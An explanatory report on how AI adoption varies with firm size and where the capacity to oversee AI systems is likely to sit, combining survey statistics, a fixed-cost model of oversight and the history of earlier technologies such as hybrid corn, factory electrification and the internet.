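# AI adoption by firm size, and where the capacity to oversee AI will sit

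## What is oversight capacity, and why would it depend on firm size?

Oversight capacity is the people, information, authority and procedures an organisation needs to notice that an AI system is going wrong and to correct or stop it. These cost money, so large firms can more easily afford them. Large firms have also adopted AI faster than small ones. But most firms are small, so a great deal of AI may still end up in firms where nobody has the means to oversee it.

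Two hypothetical organisations use the same AI model. One is a medical clinic with 20 staff and annual revenue of $3 million, where software built on the model listens to consultations and drafts the doctors' notes. The other is an insurer with 5,000 staff and annual revenue of $1.5 billion, whose claims handlers use the model to summarise medical reports. Who would notice if, after an update, the model started to leave out one drug allergy in fifty?

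At the clinic, only the doctor who signs the note could check it, since nobody else there heard the consultation. If six doctors each see 25 patients a day for 200 days a year, and one patient in ten has an allergy, each doctor will meet about ten of these omissions in a year. Spread out like that, they look like isolated mistakes. The insurer has perhaps three million summaries a year. It would need to give someone the job of checking them, but that person could compare a thousand reports that mention an allergy with their summaries and find about twenty omissions in one sitting.

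Doctors do catch errors of this sort. Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI in primary care*, surveyed 1,003 British general practitioners in August 2025, of whom 141 used AI note-taking tools. Of those users, 44% found errors in 10 to 30% of their notes, 41% corrected nearly every note, and 16% corrected a tenth of their notes or fewer. About two thirds saw 26 or more patients a day. The doctors were volunteers on an online network, and they could report only the errors they had seen, so the survey doesn't measure how many they signed off without noticing.

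### The terms

Economists who study the spread of AI often treat it as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. The idea comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, whose examples were the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor. Such a technology makes research more productive in the industries that use it, and users do much of the inventing because they have to fit it to their own work. For example, a clinic and an insurer can adapt the same AI model into different tools, which can fail in different ways.

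The statistics commonly use four size classes: micro firms (0 to 9 employees), small firms (10 to 49), medium firms (50 to 249) and large firms (250 or more). These boundaries follow the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 6 May 2003* (2003). The legal definition also limits turnover or assets, which for a small enterprise means no more than €10 million on either measure, according to Eurofound, an EU research agency. Lawmakers often use such boundaries as size thresholds, below which a rule is lighter or does not apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, adds a class of "small mid-cap" firms that have just outgrown the medium size. According to its preamble, most companies in the Union are small or medium-sized, and most of those are micro or small. The many small adopters that each use a little AI make up the long tail.

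The adoption rate is the share of firms that report using AI, with every firm counted once. An employment-weighted rate weights each firm by its number of workers. If the insurer used AI and the clinic did not, the adoption rate for the pair would be 50% and the employment-weighted rate 99.6%. Neither rate measures intensity of use, which is how much an adopter uses AI. On the figures above, the clinic uses AI more intensively, with 1,500 notes per worker a year against the insurer's 600 summaries. Adoption rates also depend on how the question is worded. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) cites a study in which 7% of American firms used AI to produce goods or services but 17% used it in some business function.

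A provider builds an AI model or system and supplies it to others, while a deployer uses one in its own work. The clinic is a deployer, and its two providers are the company that trained the model and the vendor that turned it into a note-taking product. The definition of a provider in *Article 3* of the AI Act is a little wider, because it also covers a body that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name. An insurer that built its own claims tool would therefore be both a provider and a deployer.

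An accident is unintended harm from an AI system, such as a reaction to a drug that the note should have warned against. Misuse is harm that someone deliberately uses an AI system to cause, such as when a claimant generates a false medical report or an employee uses the clinic's software to invent invoices. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, accept these terms but object that they focus attention on the last step before the harm and hide the pressures that led to it. The difference matters for oversight because someone who knows the work can see that the output is wrong in an accident, but in misuse the output may be exactly what the user asked for.

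### Four parts of oversight capacity

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight capacity as the ability to achieve oversight. It distinguishes this capacity from the oversight that people actually carry out and from the amount that the situation demands. An organisation may leave capacity unused because using it costs money or because someone is negligent. The important quantity is the gap between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved. The paper is about laboratories that hand their own research to AI, but its terms apply equally well to a clinic.

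Oversight capacity has four parts. One is a person who knows where the system tends to fail and what a good result looks like. The clinic's doctors know what belongs in a note better than any engineer does. Some users learn the failure patterns on the job. In a survey by Blease and colleagues, 38% of respondents reported more errors when several patients or carers were in the room, and 35% reported more when the patient had a complex history.

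That person also needs information on what the system is doing. A doctor reading a single note will find it hard to spot a missing fact. *For the record*, a review of voice tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, points out that to catch an omission, the reader has to recognise that something is absent from the page. Finding the lost allergies takes logs, a sample of notes to compare with recordings, and the date of the last update. The insurer can arrange to collect these, but at the clinic the vendor probably holds most of them.

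Oversight also requires the authority to stop the system, and here the small organisation may well be better off. A senior doctor who finds a fault can switch the software off the same morning. An analyst at the insurer who finds the same fault may need the claims director, the IT department and a contract manager to agree, while the summaries keep arriving.

The last part is a procedure for when the system fails. Somebody has to go back over old notes, warn patients and tell staff how to work without the tool. The AI Act's duties for deployers of high-risk systems, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, give an idea of what this involves. Deployers must keep logs for at least six months, suspend a system they have reason to think presents a risk, and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also assign oversight to people with competence, training, authority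 and support. *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that those people can understand, monitor, override and halt them.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), a group of philosophers, lawyers, psychologists and computer scientists, give a similar list in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They argue that to reduce risk, a single overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power corresponds to authority, and knowledge covers both understanding and information. Self-control and intentions can vary from day to day in the same person, which helps to explain why capacity goes unused. A doctor on the twenty-sixth patient may understand the software fully and still sign without reading. The list has no counterpart to the procedure because it describes one person,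 whereas a firm needs oversight to continue when that person is on leave.

An organisation chart can therefore be misleading about oversight capacity. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a named reviewer lacks the practical capacity to judge independently, and recommends testing what reviewers can do. The insurer is more exposed to this than the clinic because it has more reviewers to name, and a claims handler with a daily target has a strong incentive to trust the summary without opening the report.

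### Inside the firm and outside it

A firm does not have to employ everyone who oversees its AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene, often across several organisations. It separates three layers, with examples from medicine. In real time, a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's report. At the systemic level, a designer watches for declining performance over many cases and retrains the model. At the compliance level, a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to demand that retraining.

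The insurer could staff all three layers itself. The clinic has only the real-time layer, which the doctor provides, and depends on a supplier, an IT contractor or a regulator for the rest. The contractor is an intermediary, a body between provider and deployer that can take on oversight. Insurers and certifiers can also be intermediaries. The supplier sees patterns across thousands of customers but does not know what the patient said. The regulator can compel a fix but often learns of a fault only when a deployer reports it. Outside oversight therefore works best when someone inside the firm has noticed a problem.

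### The fixed-cost argument

Why should any of this depend on size? Some costs of oversight are the same however much a firm uses its system: finding someone who understands it, setting up the logs, writing the procedure. Call these F. Others arise at every use, chiefly the time it takes to check the output. Call the cost of one check v. If the firm uses the system N times a year, then

oversight cost per use = F/N + v

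As N grows, F/N shrinks towards zero while v stays the same. Suppose F is the cost of one reviewer, $150,000 a year. That is 5% of the clinic's $3 million revenue and 0.01% of the insurer's $1.5 billion. The reviewer costs the clinic $5 for each of its 30,000 notes and the insurer 5 cents for each of its three million summaries.

The cost of checking each use, v, can be large. *For the record* reports that clinicians in simulations took a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note, which at $120 an hour makes v about $9. The clinic then pays $14 per use, and the insurer pays $9.05 if its checks take as long. On these figures, the fixed cost per use exceeds the checking cost only below about 16,700 uses a year (F divided by v). A doctor working alone with 5,000 notes a year would pay $30 a note for the reviewer, and so would almost certainly do without one.

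The value of v isn't constant either. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who hands a task to AI and chooses how hard to check the result. More checking takes more effort, and it also catches more errors, which the worker then has to fix. A busy worker can therefore lower v by checking less carefully, and the accounts won't show it. Less careful checking can leave many serious errors in place. *For the record* cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

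### What the argument leaves out

Large firms have more AI systems to oversee. Castellacci stresses that one firm may use many AI applications at once, each with its own technology and purpose. A reviewer who understands the insurer's claims summaries may know nothing about its fraud detector. If the insurer runs 40 systems and each needs its own reviewer, the cost of review rises to $6 million, or 0.4% of revenue. As a share of revenue, the clinic's cost is then 12.5 times the insurer's, instead of 500 times.

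More output takes more time to check. Checking three million summaries at 4.5 minutes each would take 225,000 hours, the work of about 125 full-time staff. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues more generally that firms can expand AI output by buying computing power, while checking remains human work and grows more slowly. A second AI system could do the checking, but if both systems fail on the same cases, the errors pass through and the measured results still look good. A large firm can thus have a very low F/N while people read a falling share of its output.

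AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, may have the opposite effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that their autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure does harm. Reviewing a draft doesn't help if the agent has already sent it. Firms would then have to rely on live monitoring and a way to halt the system. Much of the cost of these is fixed, so a shift to agents would probably favour large firms.

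Small firms can also buy oversight from others. If a contractor served 50 clinics, each clinic's share of the $150,000 would be $3,000, or 0.1% of its revenue. Many small firms already rely on suppliers for the AI itself. Industry experts interviewed for *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) said this of smaller financial institutions.

Finally, the formula covers the cost of oversight but not whether a firm wants it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Uber had enough people who understood the system, and the car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision. But engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an overly sensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors.

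The expectation that oversight capacity will sit in large firms rests on two premises. The first is that AI adoption is concentrated in large firms, which may be true of the adoption rate but not of the number of adopters. The second is that firms that adopt AI go on to acquire the people, information, authority and procedures to control it. If only the first is true, the insurer has the same oversight problem as the clinic, at a hundred times the volume. If only the second is true, oversight will spread along with AI, and firms as small as the clinic will have found some way to pay for it.

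## How did earlier general-purpose technologies spread?

Large firms and rich regions have usually adopted new technologies first. The gap in adoption tends to close before the gap in how much adopters do with the technology, which can last for decades. The evidence comes from corn seed, factory motors, the internet and many other inventions, and some of it applies better to AI than the rest.

### Why large firms and rich regions go first

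Co-invention is economists' term for the work of fitting a general-purpose technology to a particular business. A wholesaler that moves its ordering onto the internet, for example, needs new software, people who can install it and buyers who have learned a different routine. Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2003), in *How Did Location Affect Adoption of the Commercial Internet?*, assume that a firm adopts once its benefits exceed its costs. Costs fall over time, so the firms with the most to gain adopt first.

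Large firms have more to gain because much of the cost is fixed. Suppose redesigning the wholesaler's ordering costs $200,000 and is worth $2,000 per worker, so that it pays in any firm with more than 100 workers. A vendor later sells a standard package that costs $10,000 and is worth $1,000 per worker, which pays in any firm with more than 10. Firms with more than 190 workers still do better with the full redesign. Smaller firms can now use the technology, but the package is worth only half as much per worker as the redesign.

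Location matters for similar reasons. Forman and colleagues list the advantages of cities: supporting infrastructure such as broadband, more specialist workers and service firms, and neighbours to learn from. They call this the urban density theory. The competing global village theory predicts that remote firms will adopt first because they gain most from cheap communication.

### How hybrid corn spread

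In the early 1930s American farmers began to replace ordinary corn seed with hybrids, which breeders made by crossing unlike parent plants. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a logistic curve to the use of hybrid seed in each state and crop district. The curve has the form

share of corn land at time t = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

and looks like an S. Growth is slow at first, fastest at the midpoint and slow again near the end. K is the ceiling, b is the speed, and a fixes the starting date. If b is 1, the share takes about four years to climb from 12% to 88% of its ceiling, and if b is 0.5 it takes eight.

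The regions differed in all three. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, explained this mainly by profit. The starting date depended on the seed companies. Because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, the companies went first to the areas where they expected to sell the most seed. Parts of Iowa and northern Illinois had 10% of their corn land under hybrids in 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia reached that level only after 1948. Southern farmers could hardly have switched much sooner, since good hybrids for the South only began to appear in the mid-1940s. Public research also helped the seed spread north faster than south, as the experiment stations in Minnesota and Wisconsin did far more work on hybrids than was proportionate to their states' share of the corn crop.

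Hybrid corn spread faster where the gain per farm was larger. Hybrids yielded 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn almost everywhere, so the gain in bushels was larger on good land. At 15%, an acre that used to yield 50 bushels gained 7.5, and one that used to yield 20 gained 3. A farmer with 100 acres of the better land would gain 750 bushels, and one with 10 acres of the poorer land would gain 30. Farmers doubted the new seed at first, and Griliches argued that a large difference takes less time to notice than a small one, so big farms on good land had both the strongest reason to switch and the clearest evidence that they should.

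Almost none of the farmers who tried hybrid corn early planted all their corn land with it the first time, and in Iowa first-time users began planting larger shares only late in the process. By 1959 hybrids covered nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt, so farms there had also come to use them to a similar extent. In the western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, the share levelled off at roughly 30 to 60% because the seed often wasn't profitable on poor, dry land. Late adopters can therefore catch up completely if the technology is worth as much to them as it was to early adopters.

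Griliches compared regions, and in most of the United States poor farmers tended to have poor corn land. This makes it hard to separate the effect of profit on adoption from the effects of wealth or education. His best evidence for profit came from the western edge of the Corn Belt, where farmers were slow to adopt hybrid corn although they were not especially poor.

### Having a technology and rebuilding around it

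Farmers could plant hybrid seed in the same fields as the old seed, but factories gained little from electric motors until firms reorganised production. In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove the machines through shafts and belts, and some machines had to stand close to it even if that didn't suit the work. According to History News Network, which summarises research by the economic historian Paul David, owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric one, and productivity barely improved. The gains came later, when firms gave workers their own small motors, moved production onto a single floor and arranged the machines in the order of the work. Firms also had to train workers and rewrite contracts, since workers now made more of the decisions.

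According to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), factories switched from shafts and belts to motors on individual machines between 1880 and 1930. Electricity saved energy, but Devine considers it more important that factories got more output from the same labour and capital. Output per unit of labour and capital in American manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause, though electricity need not have been the only one.

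Wengenroth (1993) explains in *How They Won the Market* that early hopes for the electric motor were social, because it could hardly compete with established steam engines on energy costs. People hoped it would overcome centralised industry and revive small businesses and craft shops. But craft shops had little to rearrange, and the gains that David described came from rearranging a whole factory.

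The internet went through the same two stages much faster. *Digital Dispersion* (Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein, 2002) used a market research survey of 86,879 American business sites with 100 or more employees, updated to the end of 2000. More than 88% of such sites used the internet for basic purposes, such as email and browsing. Only 12.6% made advanced use of it, to change how the business ran or to support new services such as online purchasing. Because the survey left out smaller sites, the 88% probably overstates basic use among all businesses. Very small sites rarely made advanced investments.

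Advanced use was also more common in cities. A site in an urban area of more than a million people was one and a half times as likely to have it as a site in an urban area of fewer than 250,000. Industries that rely heavily on computing cluster in big cities, which accounts for much, but not all, of the difference in internet use, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2004). Comparing sites in the same industry, Forman and colleagues found basic use more likely in rural areas and advanced use more likely in cities. This fits the global village theory for email and the urban density theory for advanced use. Remote firms could adopt email as easily as anyone because it needed almost no adaptation, but advanced use needed a lot, and help was easier to find in a city. These results come from a single point in time, so they cannot show how quickly the other sites caught up.

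The local economic gains from the internet went to a small number of places. *The Internet and Local Wages* (Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein, 2009) compared wage growth between 1995 and 2000 in 2,743 American counties. Wages grew by an average of 28.6% in the 163 counties that were already populous, rich, educated and strong in computer-using industries, and by 20.5% elsewhere. The estimates link advanced internet use to 6.5 percentage points of the growth in those 163 counties and to 0.2 points in the rest. Basic use showed no clear link with wages. The link between internet use and faster growth in the 163 counties begins in 1996, just after the commercial internet took off, which suggests that they were not simply growing faster anyway.

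### Two centuries of technology across countries

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, looked for the same split between countries. They studied 25 technologies, from spinning machinery to the internet, in 139 countries. For each technology in each country, they estimated the adoption lag, which is the time between the technology's invention and its arrival there, and the intensity of use, which is how much of it the country goes on to use, after allowing for its income.

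Since 1820, the gap between Western and other countries has narrowed in how long new technologies take to arrive but widened in how intensively they are used. On Comin and Mestieri's trend lines, a technology invented in 1820 took about 37 years to arrive in a Western country and 79 years elsewhere. For one invented in 1973, the date they give for the personal computer and the mobile phone, the lags were about 11 and 16 years. Non-Western countries used the 1820 technology at about 55% of the Western level and the 1973 technology at about 26%. Comin and Mestieri estimate that these patterns can account for 75% of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000.

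Comin and Mestieri tested whether poor countries use less technology simply because they spend more of their income on necessities. When they let demand for technology rise faster or slower than income, the gap in intensity still widened, by 0.44% a year instead of 0.50%. A more serious difficulty for comparing countries with firms is that their measure combines the number of producers who use a technology with the amount each one uses, so a low figure could mean that many producers use a little or that a few use a lot. They also do not try to explain why the gap widened.

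### Users spread faster than experts

How much a firm can do with a technology depends partly on whether the people who understand it work nearby. Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, traced these people through job advertisements. They collected phrases that first appeared in American patents after 1970, used Wikipedia to pick out those that described technologies, and found 51 million online advertisements from 2010 to 2019 that mentioned them. For the technologies that executives discussed most with investors, such as cloud computing and machine learning, 56% of the pioneering locations were in Silicon Valley or the cities between Boston and Washington.

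Jobs spread out from these places slowly, and at the estimated rate an even distribution would take more than 50 years. Jobs that used a technology spread much faster than jobs in researching, developing or producing it. Geographic concentration fell by about 3.6% a year for the first group, which halves it in about 19 years, and by about 1.4% a year for the second, which halves it in about 50. Kalyani and colleagues sorted the advertisements by keywords, and a check by hand found the sorting right in only about two thirds of cases. If those errors were random, they would make the two groups look more alike, so the real difference is probably larger.

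Employers' skill requirements also fell. In a technology's first year, 57% of its advertised jobs were in occupations that call for a degree, and 30 years later the figure was about 50%. Some of this decline came from standardisation, because mature technologies need a smaller share of developers. The study is less useful on firm size because its comparison of firms covers 10,496 larger employers and effectively leaves out small and medium-sized businesses.

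### How far the pattern fits AI

AI is easier to get than any of these technologies were. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the internet took about five years to reach the level of adoption that AI reached in two. It attributes this speed to AI running on digital equipment that firms already have, and to people being able to use it by typing or speaking, without special training. Appel and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells the AI model Claude, but their explanation is plausible. Vendors can also add AI to software that small firms already use. In the wholesaler example, this is like cutting the price of the standard package to almost nothing, so the gap in access between small and large firms should close quickly.

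Deeper use can still be expensive. For complex work, an AI model needs the right information about the business, and Appel and colleagues suggest that some firms will first have to modernise their data and reorganise to collect it. As with the rebuilding of factories, much of the cost is fixed, which favours large firms. The evidence comes from Anthropic's own customers, who adopted early, so we can infer little from it about how many firms will face this problem.

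Vendors can take over some of this work, as seed companies did for farmers. A company can build one note-taking product and sell it to thousands of clinics. But seed companies started where they could sell the most seed, and AI vendors also have an incentive to start with the largest markets. Clinics will probably get well-adapted tools long before the few small firms that repair church organs.

AI might also do part of the adapting itself. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with the observation that AI could work out how to use new technologies, as skilled workers did in the past. A small firm could then avoid much of the cost that kept earlier small firms behind.

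AI also changes faster than earlier technologies. A factory could run the same motors for years, but a firm that has built its work around one AI model may have to check that work again whenever the model changes. A firm that has to do this itself incurs the fixed cost again with every update. If the vendor does the checking instead, a small firm gets the improvement at no extra cost, along with any new faults.

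AI could break the link between depth of use and skill that held for earlier technologies. Firms that made advanced use of the internet in the 1990s needed skilled workers to install and run the systems, so they usually had someone who could tell when something went wrong. The clinic with 20 staff puts 30,000 notes a year through AI but may never have needed to hire such a person.

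## How concentrated is AI adoption in large firms?

In official surveys, large firms are between 1.75 and 3 times as likely to use AI as small ones. Small firms are so numerous, though, that those with fewer than 50 employees make up more than nine in ten adopters in the United States. But about two thirds of the American workers whose employers use AI work in firms with 250 or more staff.

### The official surveys

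The US Census Bureau surveys each employer in a panel of 1.2 million once every twelve weeks and publishes results every two weeks. In September 2023 it began asking whether businesses had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it changed the wording to "any of its business functions", which also covers work such as marketing and finance.

From December 2025 to early May 2026, 37% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 32% of those with 100 to 249 and fewer than 20% of those with four or fewer, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*. Adoption rose among firms with at least 20 employees and did not change significantly among smaller ones.

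Small firms have adopted more AI since then. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) averaged the six survey rounds up to 4 October 2026. The adoption rate was 40.7% for firms with 250 or more employees, 33.5% for those with 100 to 249 and 27.9% for those with 50 to 99. Below 50 employees, adoption varied little with size. The rate was 23.8% for firms with 20 to 49 employees, 23.3% for those with one to four, and 21 to 22% for the two size classes in between.

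Because of an executive order, the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI" since 19 October, with a note that this used to be called AI. Willison doubts this will confuse many firms, but a sudden jump or fall in the figures after that date could still come from the wording.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports a much wider gap. In 2025, 52.0% of large firms in its member countries used AI, compared with 17.4% of small ones. Across all firms, 20.2% used AI, up from 14.2% in 2024 and 8.7% in 2023.

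In the UK, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) counts a business as an adopter if it uses at least one AI technology, such as large language models, image generation or machine learning for processing data. In June 2026, 49% of businesses with 250 or more employees were adopters, compared with 28% of those with fewer than ten. Among businesses with ten or more employees, the rate rose from about 12% in September 2023 to about 35% in June 2026.

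A telephone survey by DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, produced lower figures for the same country. *AI Adoption Research* covered 3,500 private businesses with at least five employees in early 2025, and found that 36% of large businesses used AI, compared with 23% of mid-sized ones and 14% of micro ones. Growth in small firms' AI use between that survey and the ONS's can't explain most of the difference, because the Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge, used ONS data for 2025 and reported a rate of 26% for firms with fewer than 50 employees.

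### Why surveys disagree

The estimates differ even more for the United States. At the end of 2025, the adoption rate was 18% in the Census Bureau's survey and 78% in a survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve note, attributes much of this difference to sampling and weighting. The Atlanta figure is weighted by employment, and firms with 250 or more employees gave 27.4% of that survey's answers but only 2.2% of the Census Bureau's.

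Weighting probably explains less of the difference than this suggests. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) applied employment weights to the Census Bureau's data for November 2025 to January 2026. This raised the adoption rate from 18% to 32%, which closes 14 of the 60 points between the two surveys.

The rest must come from how the surveys word the question and who answers it. The Census Bureau created a rough test of wording when it broadened its question from AI use in producing goods or services to use in any business function. The last round of the old question, in October 2025, found 10% of firms using AI, according to *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). The new question found 17.3% in the first half of November, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis by the consultancy Kent Applied. Few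 firms can have adopted AI in those weeks, so most of the seven-point rise came from the new wording. Allen calculates that the reported rate in manufacturing more than doubled.

Senior executives report far more AI use than other respondents. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia, and 69% said that their firms used AI. The ONS quotes a UK figure of 71% from this research, about twice its own estimate. Executives may know of projects that junior respondents don't. In the Census Bureau's survey, 10 to 11% of respondents in late 2025 did not know whether their business used AI. But Allen also suggests that executives may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. A "yes" can mean very little use, and the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey themselves used AI for an average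 of 1.5 hours a week.

Workers also use AI without their firm deciding to adopt it. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms used it in a business function. The ONS found that 55% of employees used AI for work or education, while 35% of businesses used it. DSIT interviewed the person in charge of technology, so, as the department acknowledges, its survey misses what staff do without approval.

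This informal use probably makes the gap between large and small firms look smaller than it is. The owner of a four-person firm is likely to know whether anyone there uses a chatbot, but someone answering a survey for a 5,000-person firm often cannot know. The ONS found that large businesses were much more likely to be unsure how many of their employees used AI.

On the other hand, a large firm can qualify as an adopter much more easily. Suppose that every worker in the country has a 1% chance of using AI at work, whatever the size of the firm, and that a firm counts as an adopter if at least one worker uses it. The chance that a firm with n workers counts is then

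1 − 0.99ⁿ

If every worker had an independent 1% chance of using AI, the chance that at least one did would be 4% in a firm of four and 92% in a firm of 250. Firms apply a stricter test than this when they answer the Census Bureau, since otherwise nearly every large firm would answer "yes." Still, the adoption rate counts firms that use AI anywhere, and a large firm has many more places where it might be used.

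Payment records don't depend on what survey respondents know. Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, counts a business as an adopter in any month when it pays for an AI product. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives a rate of 55.9% for September 2026 from Ramp's index, which covers more than 85,000 businesses. In these data, adoption has spread fastest at medium-sized and large businesses, with small ones behind, according to *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog, 2026). But the records leave out free tools and AI features inside other software, and they cover only firms that chose to be Ramp's customers.

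The Census Bureau's survey is the best of these sources for counting firms because its sample resembles the population of American firms. Allen takes the same view.

### Counting adopters and workers

One size class can have a higher adoption rate than another but fewer adopters. The table below divides 10,000 typical American employers by size, using the shares of firms and employment that Allen gives from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The adoption rates are Willison's averages for October 2026. The 23% rate for firms with fewer than 50 employees is close to the average of his four classes, because 57% of all firms have fewer than five employees.

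| Employees | Firms | Adoption rate | Adopters | Share of all workers | Workers in adopting firms, as a share of all workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 9,500 | 23% | 2,185 | 26.6% | 6.1% |
| 50–99 | 260 | 27.9% | 73 | 7.6% | 2.1% |
| 100–249 | 150 | 33.5% | 50 | 9.7% | 3.2% |
| 250 or more | 90 | 40.7% | 37 | 56.2% | 22.9% |
| All | 10,000 | 23% | 2,345 | 100% | 34% |

Firms with fewer than 50 employees are 93% of the adopters, and those with 250 or more are under 2%. More than half of all adopters have fewer than five employees. Small firms' majority does not depend much on the exact adoption rates. If all 90 large firms used AI, they would be only 4% of adopters. Small firms would lose their majority only if their adoption rate fell below 1.7%.

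The pattern is nearly reversed in the last column. Large firms employ 67% of the workers whose employers use AI, and firms with fewer than 50 employees employ 18%. Small firms would need an adoption rate of about 86% to cover as many workers as large firms do now.

The total of 34% is probably too low. Bonney and colleagues estimated 32% the previous winter, when the adoption rate was five points lower. The table treats a firm of 300 workers and a firm of 300,000 alike, but the largest firms have the highest adoption rates and the most workers. In information, professional services and finance, 50 to 60% of very large firms used AI that winter. The table also leaves out self-employed people with no employees, because the Census Bureau surveys only employers. Counting them would add to the number of very small businesses.

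The column also shows how many people work for an adopter, not how many use AI. If three people in the insurer's marketing department use a chatbot, all 5,000 employees count. A survey of individuals gives a better idea of how many workers use AI. The Real-Time Population Survey, which Allen also examined, found that 41% of the American workforce used generative AI at work in November 2025. This is higher than the table's figure for late 2026, so many of those people must have worked for firms that did not report using AI.

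### How much adopters use AI

Small adopters may use AI at least as heavily for their size as large ones do. In a June 2026 ONS survey, 17% of adopters with fewer than ten employees said they used AI extensively, compared with 9% of those with 250 or more.

Multiplying these figures by the adoption rates gives the share of all firms in each size group that use AI extensively. This share is 4.8% for the smallest firms (28% × 17%) and 4.4% for large firms (49% × 9%), so the size gap nearly disappears on this measure.

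The comparison has weaknesses, starting with the question itself, which was new. The ONS calls the results early indications. Large businesses were more often unsure of the answer, which may have kept some heavy users out of the 9%. "Extensive" use also means something different in each firm. An owner who uses AI all day can make a firm of three an extensive user, while a large company would have to persuade thousands of people to change how they work. But this difference is also a reason to take the result seriously, because one enthusiast in a very small firm can put AI into most of the work within weeks without anyone else's approval.

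Large firms often use AI in only a small part of their business. Yu and colleagues collected the passages about AI from the annual reports that the large American companies in the S&P 500 file with the financial regulator, and had an AI model grade each company from 1 (no mention of using AI) to 5 (AI is central to its strategy and operations). In 2025, 11% of companies received a 5 and another 10% a 4, which means they used AI in production and expected financial results from it. About two thirds of these companies were in the technology sector. Another 18% did not mention using AI at all. Companies can get into legal trouble for false statements in these reports, so they have less reason to exaggerate than in a press release, but they may leave out uses that investors would not care about.

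Ordinary adopters also tend to make limited use of AI. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of American firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. In a European Central Bank study of about 6,000 euro area firms, around 70% used AI in 2025 but only 7% described their use as significant, according to Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress*. In the UK, the average adopter with ten or more employees used 1.6 AI technologies in June 2026, up from 1.4 in late 2023.

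Records of actual use are harder to find, and they come mostly from AI companies. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of OpenAI's chatbot that organisations buy and administer for their staff. All five researchers worked for OpenAI, as employees or contractors. Among American public companies, customers were larger and more valuable than non-customers and spent more on research. The amount of text the product generated rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold among organisations that were already customers by June 2025.

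We can't tell from these records whether large or small firms use AI more intensively. The records leave out people who use personal accounts and firms on OpenAI's other plans, and many small firms probably fall into one of those groups. The study of company characteristics covers only public companies, which are rarely small. It does show that a large firm's total use can grow several times over after the firm is counted as an adopter, without changing the adoption rate.

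### Software companies' own surveys

Some surveys suggest that nearly all small firms already use AI. Intuit, which sells the accounting software QuickBooks, found that 88% of the British small businesses it surveyed used AI regularly, up from 68% in October 2025 (Business Quarter, *British SMEs overtake US AI adoption*, 2026). If that held for all British small businesses, the ONS would be missing about two-thirds of those that use AI.

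Another British survey found much lower AI use, with 21% of businesses using it regularly and 6% having built it into daily work across the business (Enterprise Nation, *One in five small businesses regularly use AI*). Enterprise Nation, a small business network, surveyed 1,320 businesses with fewer than 250 employees in May 2026, using a sample representative by region, size and sector (*Digital and AI adoption among UK SMEs*).

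Intuit's survey came a few months later, but small firms cannot have quadrupled their use of AI in that time. The sample is a more likely explanation. Firms that keep their accounts in online software are more digital than those that use spreadsheets or paper records, so Intuit would find more AI use if it surveyed its own customers or similar firms. People who use AI are also more likely to finish an online questionnaire about technology. And a firm may count the AI features in its accounting software as regular use, which other surveys would miss.

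Enterprise Nation also has an interest in the result, because it runs a programme to help small firms adopt technology and a low figure supports its case. But its figure of 21% is close to the official rates for small firms, and it publishes how it chose its sample.

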